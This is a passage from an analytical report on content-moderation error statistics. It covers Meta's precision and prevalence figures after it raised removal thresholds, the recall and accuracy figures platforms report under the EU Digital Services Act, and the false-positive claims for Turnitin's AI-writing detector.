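Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter, weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, according to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

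Both figures appear to compare numbers of mistakes, which fall whenever a company removes less, even if its judgement is no better. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, and those for bullying and harassment from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. The digital-rights organisation SMEX called the fall in mistakes a by-product of less proactive enforcement.

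Precision is a better test of that criticism because it does not automatically improve when removals fall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These latest figures are at or slightly above the top of the range Meta estimated for December 2024.

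The improvement in precision looks too small to explain a 75% fall in mistakes. If precision in the United States rose from between 80% and 90% to about 90%, removals there must also have fallen by between half and three quarters for mistakes to fall that much. This check is rough because US precision may be higher than the worldwide average, and the two estimates may cover different things. The first excluded large spam attacks, while Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), which explains how the company now counts wrong removals, uses spam as one of its examples.

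Spam also makes the overall precision figure hard to interpret. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If Meta made 300 million spam removals at 91% precision and 8 million violence removals at 60%, overall precision would still be 90%. For this reason, Meta calculates wrong removals separately for each type of violation before adding them up. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives totals of 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. That is about 570,000 a day across the two platforms, after most of the improvement Meta had claimed.

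### How Meta estimates what it missed

A count of removals cannot show whether Meta is missing more violating posts. If removals for bullying fall by a third, users may be posting less of it, or the filters may be letting more through. The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that Meta found before a user reported them, cannot show this either, because it falls when a company decides to wait for reports, whatever happens to the amount of bullying. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* concluded from a 20% drop in proactive detection of bullying during 2025 that users were seeing more of it, which the drop alone does not establish. Meta had warned in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

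Meta measures this by prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating content. Its staff sample views from Facebook or Instagram and label the post behind each one as violating or not. Because the sample comes from everything people saw, it includes posts that no filter flagged and no user reported. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gave this as a reason for choosing the measure.

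Measuring prevalence requires very large samples. Reviewers would need about 1.15 million randomly chosen views to place a prevalence of 0.075% between 0.07% and 0.08% with 95% confidence. Meta says it reduces the work by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely, and that it publishes only an upper limit for the rarest kinds of violations.

Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating content despite Meta's enforcement, so it depends partly on how much of that content users post. Because it counts views rather than posts, a post that Meta removes after 50,000 people have seen it adds 50,000 views, while a threat that only its target reads adds one. Raising a removal threshold could therefore leave up many more violating posts that few people see and hardly change the published figure.

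The figure leaves out some misses. The samples exclude private messages. For bullying, reviewers count only cases they can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Bullying and Harassment*, so they would not count a joke that only the victim's classmates would recognise as cruel.

### Prevalence after the change

Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise, about one more view in every 10,000, to a spike in sharing in March. The new rate was roughly half the 0.14–0.15% that Meta reported when it first published this figure (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021, *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*).

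Violent and graphic content rose much further.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher again | Its changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
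| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the higher threshold may not have caused all of the increase. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples, and better-trained reviewers may recognise violations that others missed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier rise in violent content to better training, months before the company raised its thresholds. Meta could have shown how much the new training mattered by having reviewers label one sample under both the old and new methods and publishing both results. Without that comparison, readers cannot reliably compare figures from before the summer of 2025 with later ones.

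The best evidence that the higher bar let more through is Meta's own explanation for the rise in the second quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to its changes to reduce mistakes and did not mention increased sharing. It had little reason to blame its own policy if another explanation was available. The fall in the fourth quarter is further evidence. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), adjusting the detection systems cut the share by about a fifth within one quarter, so the earlier settings had been letting through content Meta could catch.

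"Real-world events" may well explain the rise in 2026, since wars and attacks produce violent footage, and the share on Instagram rose by the same 0.05 points. But a higher miss rate multiplies the effect of such events, because the filter lets through more of the added violent content.

The worldwide average may also hide a larger change in the United States, the only country for which Meta reported the early fall in mistakes. If American users accounted for a tenth of all views and the prevalence of bullying in those views doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, the worldwide figure would rise only to 0.077%. Meta could still describe prevalence as "largely unchanged for most problem areas", as it did in May 2025.

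Meta uses prevalence as "a benchmark to work against", as Davis and Bhattacharyya had called it. When violent content rose in 2025, the company revised its enforcement guidance and later its detection systems. Its integrity reports do not give a prevalence level at which it would lower the thresholds again, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.20% is within the range it expects.

### When the rules change too

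Meta changed its rules at the same time as its thresholds. Zuckerberg said it would drop restrictions on topics "like immigration and gender". Once Meta drops a rule, leaving up a post that broke only that rule no longer counts as a miss, and a filter's removal of the post counts as a mistake.

The hypothetical figures below show how much this can change an error rate. Suppose 1,000 out of a million posts break the old rules. The company then permits 200 of those 1,000, including 50 that its filter had been removing.

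| | Old rules | New rules, same filter | New rules, filter updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Posts removed | 900 | 900 | 850 |
| Correct removals | 765 | 715 | 715 |
| Wrong removals | 135 | 185 | 135 |
| Precision | 85.0% | 79.4% | 84.1% |
| Violating posts missed | 235 | 85 | 85 |
| Miss rate | 23.5% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Users see the same posts in the first and second columns, yet the miss rate falls by more than half. Updating the filter then shows them 50 more posts without increasing misses. Prevalence would fall in much the same way, because reviewers label the samples under the current rules.

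This matters most for hateful conduct, which covers attacks on people for characteristics such as ethnicity or gender. Removals in that category fell by 54% in a year, but the published totals do not show how much of the fall came from looser rules, higher thresholds or a change in what people posted. Even if prevalence stayed stable, users could have seen more of what Meta used to call hate speech. Prevalence did rise for violent content, which is a cleaner test of the thresholds because Zuckerberg did not announce looser rules for it.

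### Supporters, critics and outside checks

Some free-expression groups supported the aim. Soon after the announcement, the digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and mentioned reports of mistakes that led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would loosen restrictions for everyone, not only on contested American political topics. In a later article, EFF supported less automated flagging in theory but doubted that Meta, given its record, would do it carefully. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, was pleased that Meta had recognised the problems but unsure that its plans would solve them.

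Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, had also pressed it to remove fewer posts by mistake. Meta credits the board with helping its staff make better use of a system that gives posts additional review. Like the January change, that advice addresses mistaken removals, but it does not require Meta to stop looking for minor violations.

Critics relied mainly on Meta's own numbers. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* contrasted the two increases with Meta's presentation of the quarter as a success. Social Media Today argued that less enforcement inevitably means fewer mistakes and more harmful content. The rise in violent content supports this, but Meta reported no clear increase in most other categories.

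Independent evidence is scarce. Sarang announced in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that the accounting firm EY had examined the enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021 and found the figures fairly stated. In its opinion, printed in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), EY cautions that different acceptable methods can produce "materially different measurements". The audit predates both the higher thresholds and the new labelling.

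In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (cited in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Meta listed no notable rise in hateful conduct for the first half of that year. Both findings could be correct, because the center may count some comments as hateful that Meta now permits, and Meta's measure is based on views, so comments with few readers barely affect it.

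### A better filter instead of a higher threshold

The tradeoff Zuckerberg described applies to any given filter, but a more accurate filter can reduce both kinds of error, and Meta says its newer AI systems do. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company reports that these systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Precision held steady or improved over roughly the same period, so the decline does not appear to have come from removing posts more freely.

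Meta has also begun to use AI to measure prevalence, and in March 2026 it said that its next reports would reflect this. If the models that label the samples resemble those that remove posts, they may fail on the same content, as Karne found with monitors and the model they protected. If both models classified a violating post as harmless, it would stay online and would not be counted in the prevalence estimate. To detect such errors, people would have to label part of the sample without seeing the model's label.

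## The accuracy figures that EU law makes platforms publish

Meta's quarterly integrity reports focus on prevalence and precision. In the European Union, Meta and other very large platforms must also publish recall, the share of violating content that their automated systems catch. The first figures in a common format appeared in February 2026, when Facebook reported accuracy of 100% and recall of 52%.

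### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires providers to report on any automated moderation they use, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give those indicators for each of the EU's 24 official languages. These platforms report every six months, and most other providers once a year.

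The early reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which the largest platforms first used for the second half of 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system, such as each classifier, and explain in up to 5,000 characters how they calculated the figures. The template also has a field for how much violating content users saw, for example as a share of all views, which is how Meta defines prevalence.

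The template does not prescribe how to draw the test sample and has no field for its size. It also sets no minimum for any of the three indicators, so a platform that reports a recall of 10% meets its reporting duty as fully as one that reports 99%. A payment provider with too much fraud, by contrast, loses an exemption.

The instructions also ask for all three indicators "for automatically removed content". A sample of removed posts is enough to measure precision but not recall, which also depends on the violating posts that the system left up. Each platform therefore has to decide where to look for those posts.

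### How accuracy can be 100% when half the violations are missed

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first harmonised figures from eight platforms. YouTube reported its results for advertisements separately.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
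| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

As in the million-message example, accuracy can be high because almost all items are harmless. Suppose Facebook's systems screen the same mix, 1,000,000 posts of which 1,000 break the rules. The precision and recall that Facebook reported would give the following results.

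| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 22 | 998,978 | 999,000 |

The systems would be right about 999,498 posts, or 99.95%, which rounds to 100%. A system that removed nothing would score 99.9%, which also rounds to 100%.

YouTube's figures for user content are even more extreme. They are consistent with a sample in which about 1.1% of items break the rules. In a million such items, the system would catch 16 of roughly 10,800 violations and wrongly flag two or three harmless items. Its accuracy would be 98.92%, the same as that of a system that flagged nothing. Ranking the platforms on accuracy alone would still place YouTube above Pinterest and TikTok, which both report catching more than 90% of violations.

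A recall of 0.15% is implausible for YouTube's moderation as a whole. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If those were only 0.15% of all violations, there would have been about 20 billion violations, or more than 40 for every monthly user YouTube reported in the EU. The 0.15% figure may cover only a small part of YouTube's moderation, or it may be a reporting error. Trujillo and colleagues do not explain it, though they note that YouTube gave ranges where the template asks for single values.

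### What counts as a miss

A platform can calculate recall against all the violating content on its service or only against the violations it eventually found. Suppose users post 1,000 violating items. Automated systems remove 520, moderators and user reports lead to the removal of another 30, and nobody finds the remaining 450. The automated systems' recall is 52% if the platform counts all 1,000 violations and about 95% if it counts only the 550 that were found.

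TikTok appears to use something like the second method. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the company said automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. TikTok entered the same numbers in the template as recall and precision. If "violating content" means content that TikTok found, the recall figure is the share of enforcement done by automated systems, and violations that nobody found do not lower it.

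The three figures for each platform give a further clue about where it looked. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and π the share of the sample that breaks the rules. For every violating item in the sample, the system makes an average of 1 − R misses and R(1 − P)/P wrong flags. Multiplying the sum of these by π gives the overall error rate, 1 − A, so

π = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P).

The results below assume that all three figures for a platform come from one sample. Rounding makes some of them approximate.

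| Platform | Share of the sample that breaks the rules |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Below 1% |
| YouTube, user content | About 1% |
| Instagram | Below 2% |
| LinkedIn | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads | About 59% |
| Pinterest | About 74% |
| X | About 75% |
| TikTok | About 96% |
| Snapchat | No possible value |

Facebook's and Instagram's figures are consistent with samples of ordinary traffic, where violations are rare. TikTok's figures would require a sample made up almost entirely of violating content. Adding violations to a test set reduces the labelling needed, but if a platform finds them through its own filters, moderators and user reports, the test set will leave out violations that all three missed.

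Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures cannot all come from one sample. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged several systems or measured the indicators on different content.

X's recall of 98.65% may depend on which violations its systems look for. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a Danish government study of the same reports, found that 90% of X's own-initiative decisions fell in a group covering dangerous products, fraud and fake accounts. Most of those decisions concerned fake accounts. The figure could therefore be accurate for fake accounts but little evidence of how well the systems detect hate speech.

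User reports give a rough check on X's recall figure. X took 388,095 actions after people reported content as illegal, compared with 20.87 million on its own initiative. The reported items make up 1.8% of the total, already more than the 1.35% that X's recall implies its systems missed. Both figures can be right, because some of what people report, such as defamation, may be outside what X's classifiers are meant to find. The 1.35% therefore can't be read as the share of all illegal or violating content that gets past X.

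The published figures therefore do not show which platforms have better filters. If two platforms use identical filters, the one that searches more thoroughly for its misses will report lower recall, and the template does not correct for this. Facebook's 52% may reflect a weaker filter, a more thorough search, or both. Meta also raised its removal thresholds in early 2025, which would have lowered recall.

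It is also unclear which decisions the error rates cover. Platforms must send the Commission a record of each moderation decision for a public database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in the template but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, yet supposedly dealt with the content on the day it was posted, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

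### Missing results by language

Results by language matter because a filter can do badly in a small language without lowering the overall figure much. If 95% of violations are in languages where a filter's recall is 54%, and the other 5% are in languages where it is 14%, the overall recall is still 52%.

Only Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn as reporting by language in one place and by country in another.

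Results by country are a poor substitute for results by language. A result for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, and a result for any country includes posts in foreign languages. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content, or that the type of content makes this impossible. Pinterest's omission probably reflects its focus on images, and the template excludes image-only violations from the language results. That exclusion is sensible, but it means the language figures cover only part of what the filters do.

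Even a complete set of 24 results may be imprecise. If a platform tested its filter on 100 violating posts in Maltese and caught 52, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 42% to 62%. Facebook and Instagram together reported one moderator who speaks Maltese, two who speak Latvian and three who speak Estonian. Unless Meta has other people or models to label posts in these languages, its samples are probably small.

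### Appeals as a check on precision

Users can appeal a platform's decision, first to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

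These percentages look very different from a precision of 96% or 97%, but both can be correct. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 30 of them by mistake, so precision is 97%. If users appeal half of the mistaken removals and 2% of the correct ones, the platform receives about 34 appeals, of which 15 are justified. If it decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 44% of them, although only 3% of its removals were wrong.

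Cases that reach the dispute bodies are even less typical, because most people accept the platform's answer or give up. The three platforms received about five million internal complaints a month in the second half of 2025, compared with 1,800 disputes in half a year.

Comparing the number of reversals with the number of moderation actions is more informative. The table combines the complaint figures compiled by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati with the own-initiative actions counted by Trujillo and colleagues. The second column is one minus the precision in the platform's report.

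| Platform | Removals that are wrong, by stated precision | Complaints fully or partly upheld | Reversals as a share of own-initiative actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4% | 30% | 1.1% |
| Instagram | 3% | 40% | 6.1% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 69% | 2.5% |
| Pinterest | 4% | 28% | 0.05% |
| Snapchat | 6% | 12% | 0.1% |
| TikTok | 2.4% | 46% | 2.7% |
| X | 0.2% | 6% | 0.2% |
| YouTube, user content | 13.7% | 27% | At most 0.4% |

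The last column is only approximate. Complaints also cover human decisions, account suspensions and refusals to act on a user's report, while precision is supposed to cover automatic removals. The Danish study did not compare complaints with actions, because the reports give no total for all moderation. But the great majority of actions are own-initiative, so the comparison should still show any large discrepancies.

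Instagram's figures show the clearest mismatch. Its stated precision implies about three mistakes in every 100 automatic removals, but it reversed about six decisions for every 100 actions it took, and some wrongly treated users must have decided not to appeal. Instagram's error rate may be much higher for suspended accounts or human decisions than for automatic removals, or its appeal reviewers may be more lenient than the people who labelled the test sample. An auditor with access to the individual cases could find out which explanation is right.

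A low share of reversals does not confirm a platform's figures. A 4% error rate on Pinterest's 184 million actions would mean more than seven million mistakes, yet the platform received only about 330,000 complaints. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that people may not complain because they do not know that the platform restricted their content or because the procedure is unclear. X's share of reversals, by contrast, is low because about three quarters of the complaints it received never led to a decision. Among the complaints it decided, it upheld closer to a quarter.

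Appeals also provide little evidence about recall. Someone whose violating post stays up has no reason to appeal. A user who reported the post can appeal if the platform refuses to act, but those appeals reveal only misses that somebody noticed and reported. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content, so users may report fewer violations than they notice.

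### Who uses the figures

The Commission introduced the templates to make reports comparable. Its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), published just after the first deadline, gives the example of comparing how many decisions platforms make about scams or cyber violence. Neither this publication nor the Commission's February announcement about the 50 million reversed decisions mentions error rates.

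Researchers have so far used the figures mainly to judge the quality of the reporting. Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's harmonised report for format, consistency and completeness. X and Facebook tied for the highest score, 4.67 out of 5, and YouTube received the lowest, 3.50. These scores do not assess how well a platform measured its misses. The Danish study's main findings cover moderators, complaints and numbers of decisions, but not accuracy, precision or recall.

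TikTok has used its accuracy figures in publicity. TikTok (2025) presented an earlier DSA report under the heading "Strong accuracy against violative content", and TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* repeated the claim to advertisers and described the service as suitable for their brands. When the harmonised report appeared, trade publications including Global Dating Insights reported the 93.8% and 97.6% figures. Global Dating Insights described the 97.6% as high accuracy, which a reader could easily take to cover missed content as well, although the figure covers only content that TikTok's systems acted on.

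Independent auditors are better able to check the numbers, because the DSA requires an audit of each very large platform at least once a year. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), which covers the year to May 2025, lists recommendations about Articles 14 and 16 but none about Article 15, which requires platforms to report error rates. The auditor may have found Google's figures satisfactory, but the audit came before the template required platforms to report recall.

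A second round of harmonised reports, for the first half of 2026, came out in August. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists new reports from YouTube, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X, among others. Because both rounds use the same format, readers can compare a platform's recall between them, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different platforms.

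The comparison still works only if the platform keeps its method and its rules the same. The template requires platforms to disclose substantive changes in how they calculate their numbers, and the regulation allows them to correct published reports. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) records that Snapchat's owner has already reissued its first harmonised report. Anyone comparing Snap's two rounds of reporting therefore needs to check which version of the first they are using.

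## Turnitin's false-positive rate of under 1 percent and the universities

Platforms that report under EU law describe filters they run themselves, whereas Turnitin publishes error rates for a detector of AI-written text that thousands of schools and universities use. In 2023 the company, which sells software for checking students' work, told them all that the detector wrongly flags less than 1% of human-written papers. Some universities switched the detector off, partly because of that figure, while others kept it but limited how staff could use its results.

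Turnitin is the vendor, and each university is an operator. A false positive occurs when the detector flags a paper that a student wrote without AI. This can lead to a misconduct case against an innocent student, so universities have argued more about false positives than about AI-written papers that the detector misses.

By July 2023, almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had enabled the detector, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). This is weak evidence that they trusted the 1% figure. Vanderbilt University complained in *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) that Turnitin had turned the feature on with less than a day's notice and, at first, no way to turn it off.

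### How the claim changed after launch

The detector splits a paper into overlapping passages of a few hundred words and scores each one between 0 and 1. Each sentence gets the average score of the passages that contain it, and the detector highlights the sentence if that average is above a threshold. The instructor sees the percentage of the text that the detector attributes to AI. According to Turnitin's white paper (2024), a paper counts as AI-generated only if more than 20% of its sentences are above the threshold.

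Before the launch in April 2023, Turnitin made the claim without this condition. In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, gave a false-positive rate of less than 1% and wrote that when Turnitin reports AI writing, "we're very sure there is".

Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) acknowledged that its detector was producing different results in real use than in laboratory tests. It had run 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT through the detector and found that false positives were more common when the score was below 20%. Turnitin marked those scores with an asterisk and raised the minimum length of a paper from 150 to 300 words. It also changed how it handled opening and closing sentences, where false positives were more common. Its claim of a false-positive rate under 1% now covered only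 documents with more than 20% AI writing, and it gave a separate rate of about 4% for individual sentences.

Turnitin did not disclose the false-positive rate for scores below 20%, as K-12 Dive pointed out, so an instructor who acted on a score of 12% had no published error rate to consult. Turnitin had considered hiding these scores but kept them because educators wanted to see them. It stopped showing them in July 2024, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026).

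Schwartz and Riley of the University of Denver alerted colleagues to the change in the claim. The new wording is easy to misread. Turnitin defines a false positive as a paper with no AI writing in it, so a false-positive rate for documents "with over 20% of AI writing" makes sense only if the 20% is the detector's score. Even then, the claim could mean that fewer than 1% of human-written papers score above 20%, or that fewer than 1% of papers scoring above 20% are human-written. Turnitin meant the first, since it explained the figure as one in every 100 human-written documents. The company's tests do not establish the second.

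Turnitin bases the first claim on a test of 719,877 papers that students had submitted before 2019. Its second model, launched in December 2023, flagged 0.51% of them, and the original model flagged 0.70%. The second model's roughly 3,700 wrong flags give a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 0.53%.

A false-positive rate measured on old papers, even one with a narrow confidence interval, may not apply if students now write differently. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who read a lot of AI-generated text may start to write like it, and that papers from before 2019 cannot show how often a detector will flag these people's work. Turnitin's results also vary between collections of writing. On about 9,000 human-written essays, the original model wrongly flagged 1.30% of those by native English speakers and 1.35% of those by learners.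 Both rates are above 1%, so the claim of under 1% did not hold for every kind of student writing, even in the company's own tests. The second model reduced the rates to 0.87% and 0.86%. The similar rates for the two groups are some evidence that this detector does not share the bias against non-native writers that researchers have found in other detectors.

### What the detector misses

Turnitin chose the sentence threshold and the 20% cutoff to keep the false-positive rate for documents below 1%, the opposite of OpenAI's approach, which set a minimum recall. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, Turnitin reported a recall of 84.2% in August 2023, or a miss rate of about 16%. The miss rates below are calculated from the recall figures in the 2024 white paper, which cover several kinds of text.

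| Test documents | Number | Miss rate, original model | Miss rate, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 2,970 | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| AI-written, then reworded by another AI tool | 1,768 | 48.3% | 21.7% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 7,610 | 60.3% | 23.2% |
| Written by Llama-2 | 6,649 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Written by Gemini Pro 1.0 | 3,550 | Not tested | 12.8% |

Turnitin's original model mainly detected text from GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time. It missed three in five papers written by GPT-4, which was available to paying subscribers. A university that relied on the overall miss rate of 16% would have greatly underestimated how many GPT-4 papers went undetected.

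Outside researchers found more missed AI texts. Mount Royal University cites a 2024 study by Perkins and colleagues in which Turnitin detected 50% of unmodified AI texts but only 7.9% after simple changes, such as added spelling errors. It also cites a test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which none reached 80% accuracy. Turnitin cites the same test in its favour, because its detector flagged no human writing as AI. Both results can be correct, since a detector that never flags human writing will still have low accuracy if it misses enough AI writing.

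Missed AI use also affects fairness. Bassett and colleagues argue that when students can evade a detector with a little effort, it mostly catches those who are less skilled with AI or lack access to better tools.

### Four in every hundred highlighted sentences

Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, explained the 4% rate as the likelihood that a highlighted sentence was written by a human. That is one minus precision, the share of highlighted sentences that are human-written, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of human-written sentences that are highlighted.

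Turnitin's white paper gives a real false-positive rate for sentences. The original model highlighted 0.42% of sentences in papers with no AI writing, about a tenth of the 4% figure. Both numbers could be right. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 sentences are AI-written. With its sentence recall of 91.22%, the model would highlight 9,122 of those. At the 0.42% rate, it would also highlight 378 of the 90,000 human-written sentences, which is 4% of everything highlighted. If only 1,000 sentences were AI-written, the same error rates would make about 31% of the highlighted sentences human-written.

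The match at 10% may be a coincidence, because Turnitin did not say what mix of text its 4% came from. Turnitin found that 90% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were within three sentences of AI writing, so the 4% applies mainly to papers that combine human and AI text. In a paper written entirely without AI, every highlighted sentence is a mistake. An instructor cannot use the 4% to tell which kind of paper a student has submitted.

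### The chance that a flagged paper was written by AI

Bassett and colleagues describe the same confusion for whole papers. Staff who learn that a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% may conclude that a flagged paper is 99% likely to be AI-written. The correct probability is the detector's precision, which also depends on its recall and on the base rate, here the share of all papers that are AI-written:

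P(AI-written, given a flag) = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In this formula, π is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. The table applies the 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate from their example to 10,000 papers.

| Share of papers that are AI-written | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flagged paper is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 90.9% |
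| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 95.7% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 70 | 97.5% |

A university can calculate the maximum share of flags that are wrong without knowing the base rate, which is the share of papers written with AI. Bassett and colleagues go too far when they conclude that staff can never know how likely a flag is to be right because nobody knows the base rate in a real class. If the detector flags no more than 1% of human-written papers, wrong flags cannot exceed 1% of all papers. By July 2023 it had flagged 10.3% of the 65 million papers it had checked, so at most about one in ten of those flags was wrong. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays since October 2025 had scored above 80%, up from 3% in 2023. On the same assumption, at most one flag in 15 would now be wrong. Flags may have become more reliable on average while universities were abandoning the detector.

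The calculation depends entirely on the 1% figure. If the true false-positive rate on current student writing were 5%, nearly half of the flags in 2023 could have been wrong. The 1% limit is also an average over all users, and it offers little reassurance to students in a class where nobody uses AI. In such a class of 50 students, a 1% rate means about a 40% chance that the detector wrongly flags at least one paper.

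Bassett and colleagues also argue that a score cannot show that an offence is more likely than not, which is the standard of proof many universities use in misconduct cases. But in their own example, a flag would meet that standard whenever more than about 1.1% of papers are AI-written. Even if 10% were, a university that punished every flagged student would still punish one innocent student for every ten who had used AI. Some of those ten may also have done nothing wrong, because Turnitin's totals include assignments for which instructors allowed AI.

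### Vanderbilt's 750 papers and Washington State's 1,485

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly labelled about 750 of them. Nearly all of the 75,000 must have been human-written, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. But Turnitin had claimed a rate of less than 1%. The number would have been about 525 at the original model's measured rate of 0.70%, and about 380 at the second model's 0.51%.

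Vanderbilt legitimately used the rate to estimate how many students the detector might harm. A university may decide that 380 wrong flags a year are too many even if more than 90% of flags are right. The rate was only one of Vanderbilt's reasons. Turnitin had not explained what patterns the detector looks for, and Vanderbilt doubted that detection would keep working as AI models improved.

Washington State University made a similar calculation when it cancelled the detector in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, told instructors that a 1% rate implied almost 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 assessments the university checked in autumn 2024. Some of that work was surely AI-written, though, and only human-written work can produce a false positive. If 15% of it was AI-written, a 1% rate would give about 1,260 wrong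 flags, and the second model's measured rate would give about 640.

Davis, the university's vice provost, described Turnitin's claimed rate as 1–2%, citing another university's library guide. USC (2023) also changed the figure, telling its staff in April 2023 that Turnitin admitted to a false-positive rate of "at least 1%", which turns an upper limit into a lower one. The University of Melbourne instead overstated the detector's reliability. In its *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection*, it told students that sentences must reach a 98% threshold before the detector flags them, and that if the tool attributes 40% of a text to AI, it is "98% confident that is the case". A score of 0.98 can be treated as a 98% probability only if somebody has checked that such scores are right 98% of the time. Turnitin's own explanation of the 4% figure would mean that highlighted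 sentences are AI-written 96% of the time.

### Rules against sole reliance

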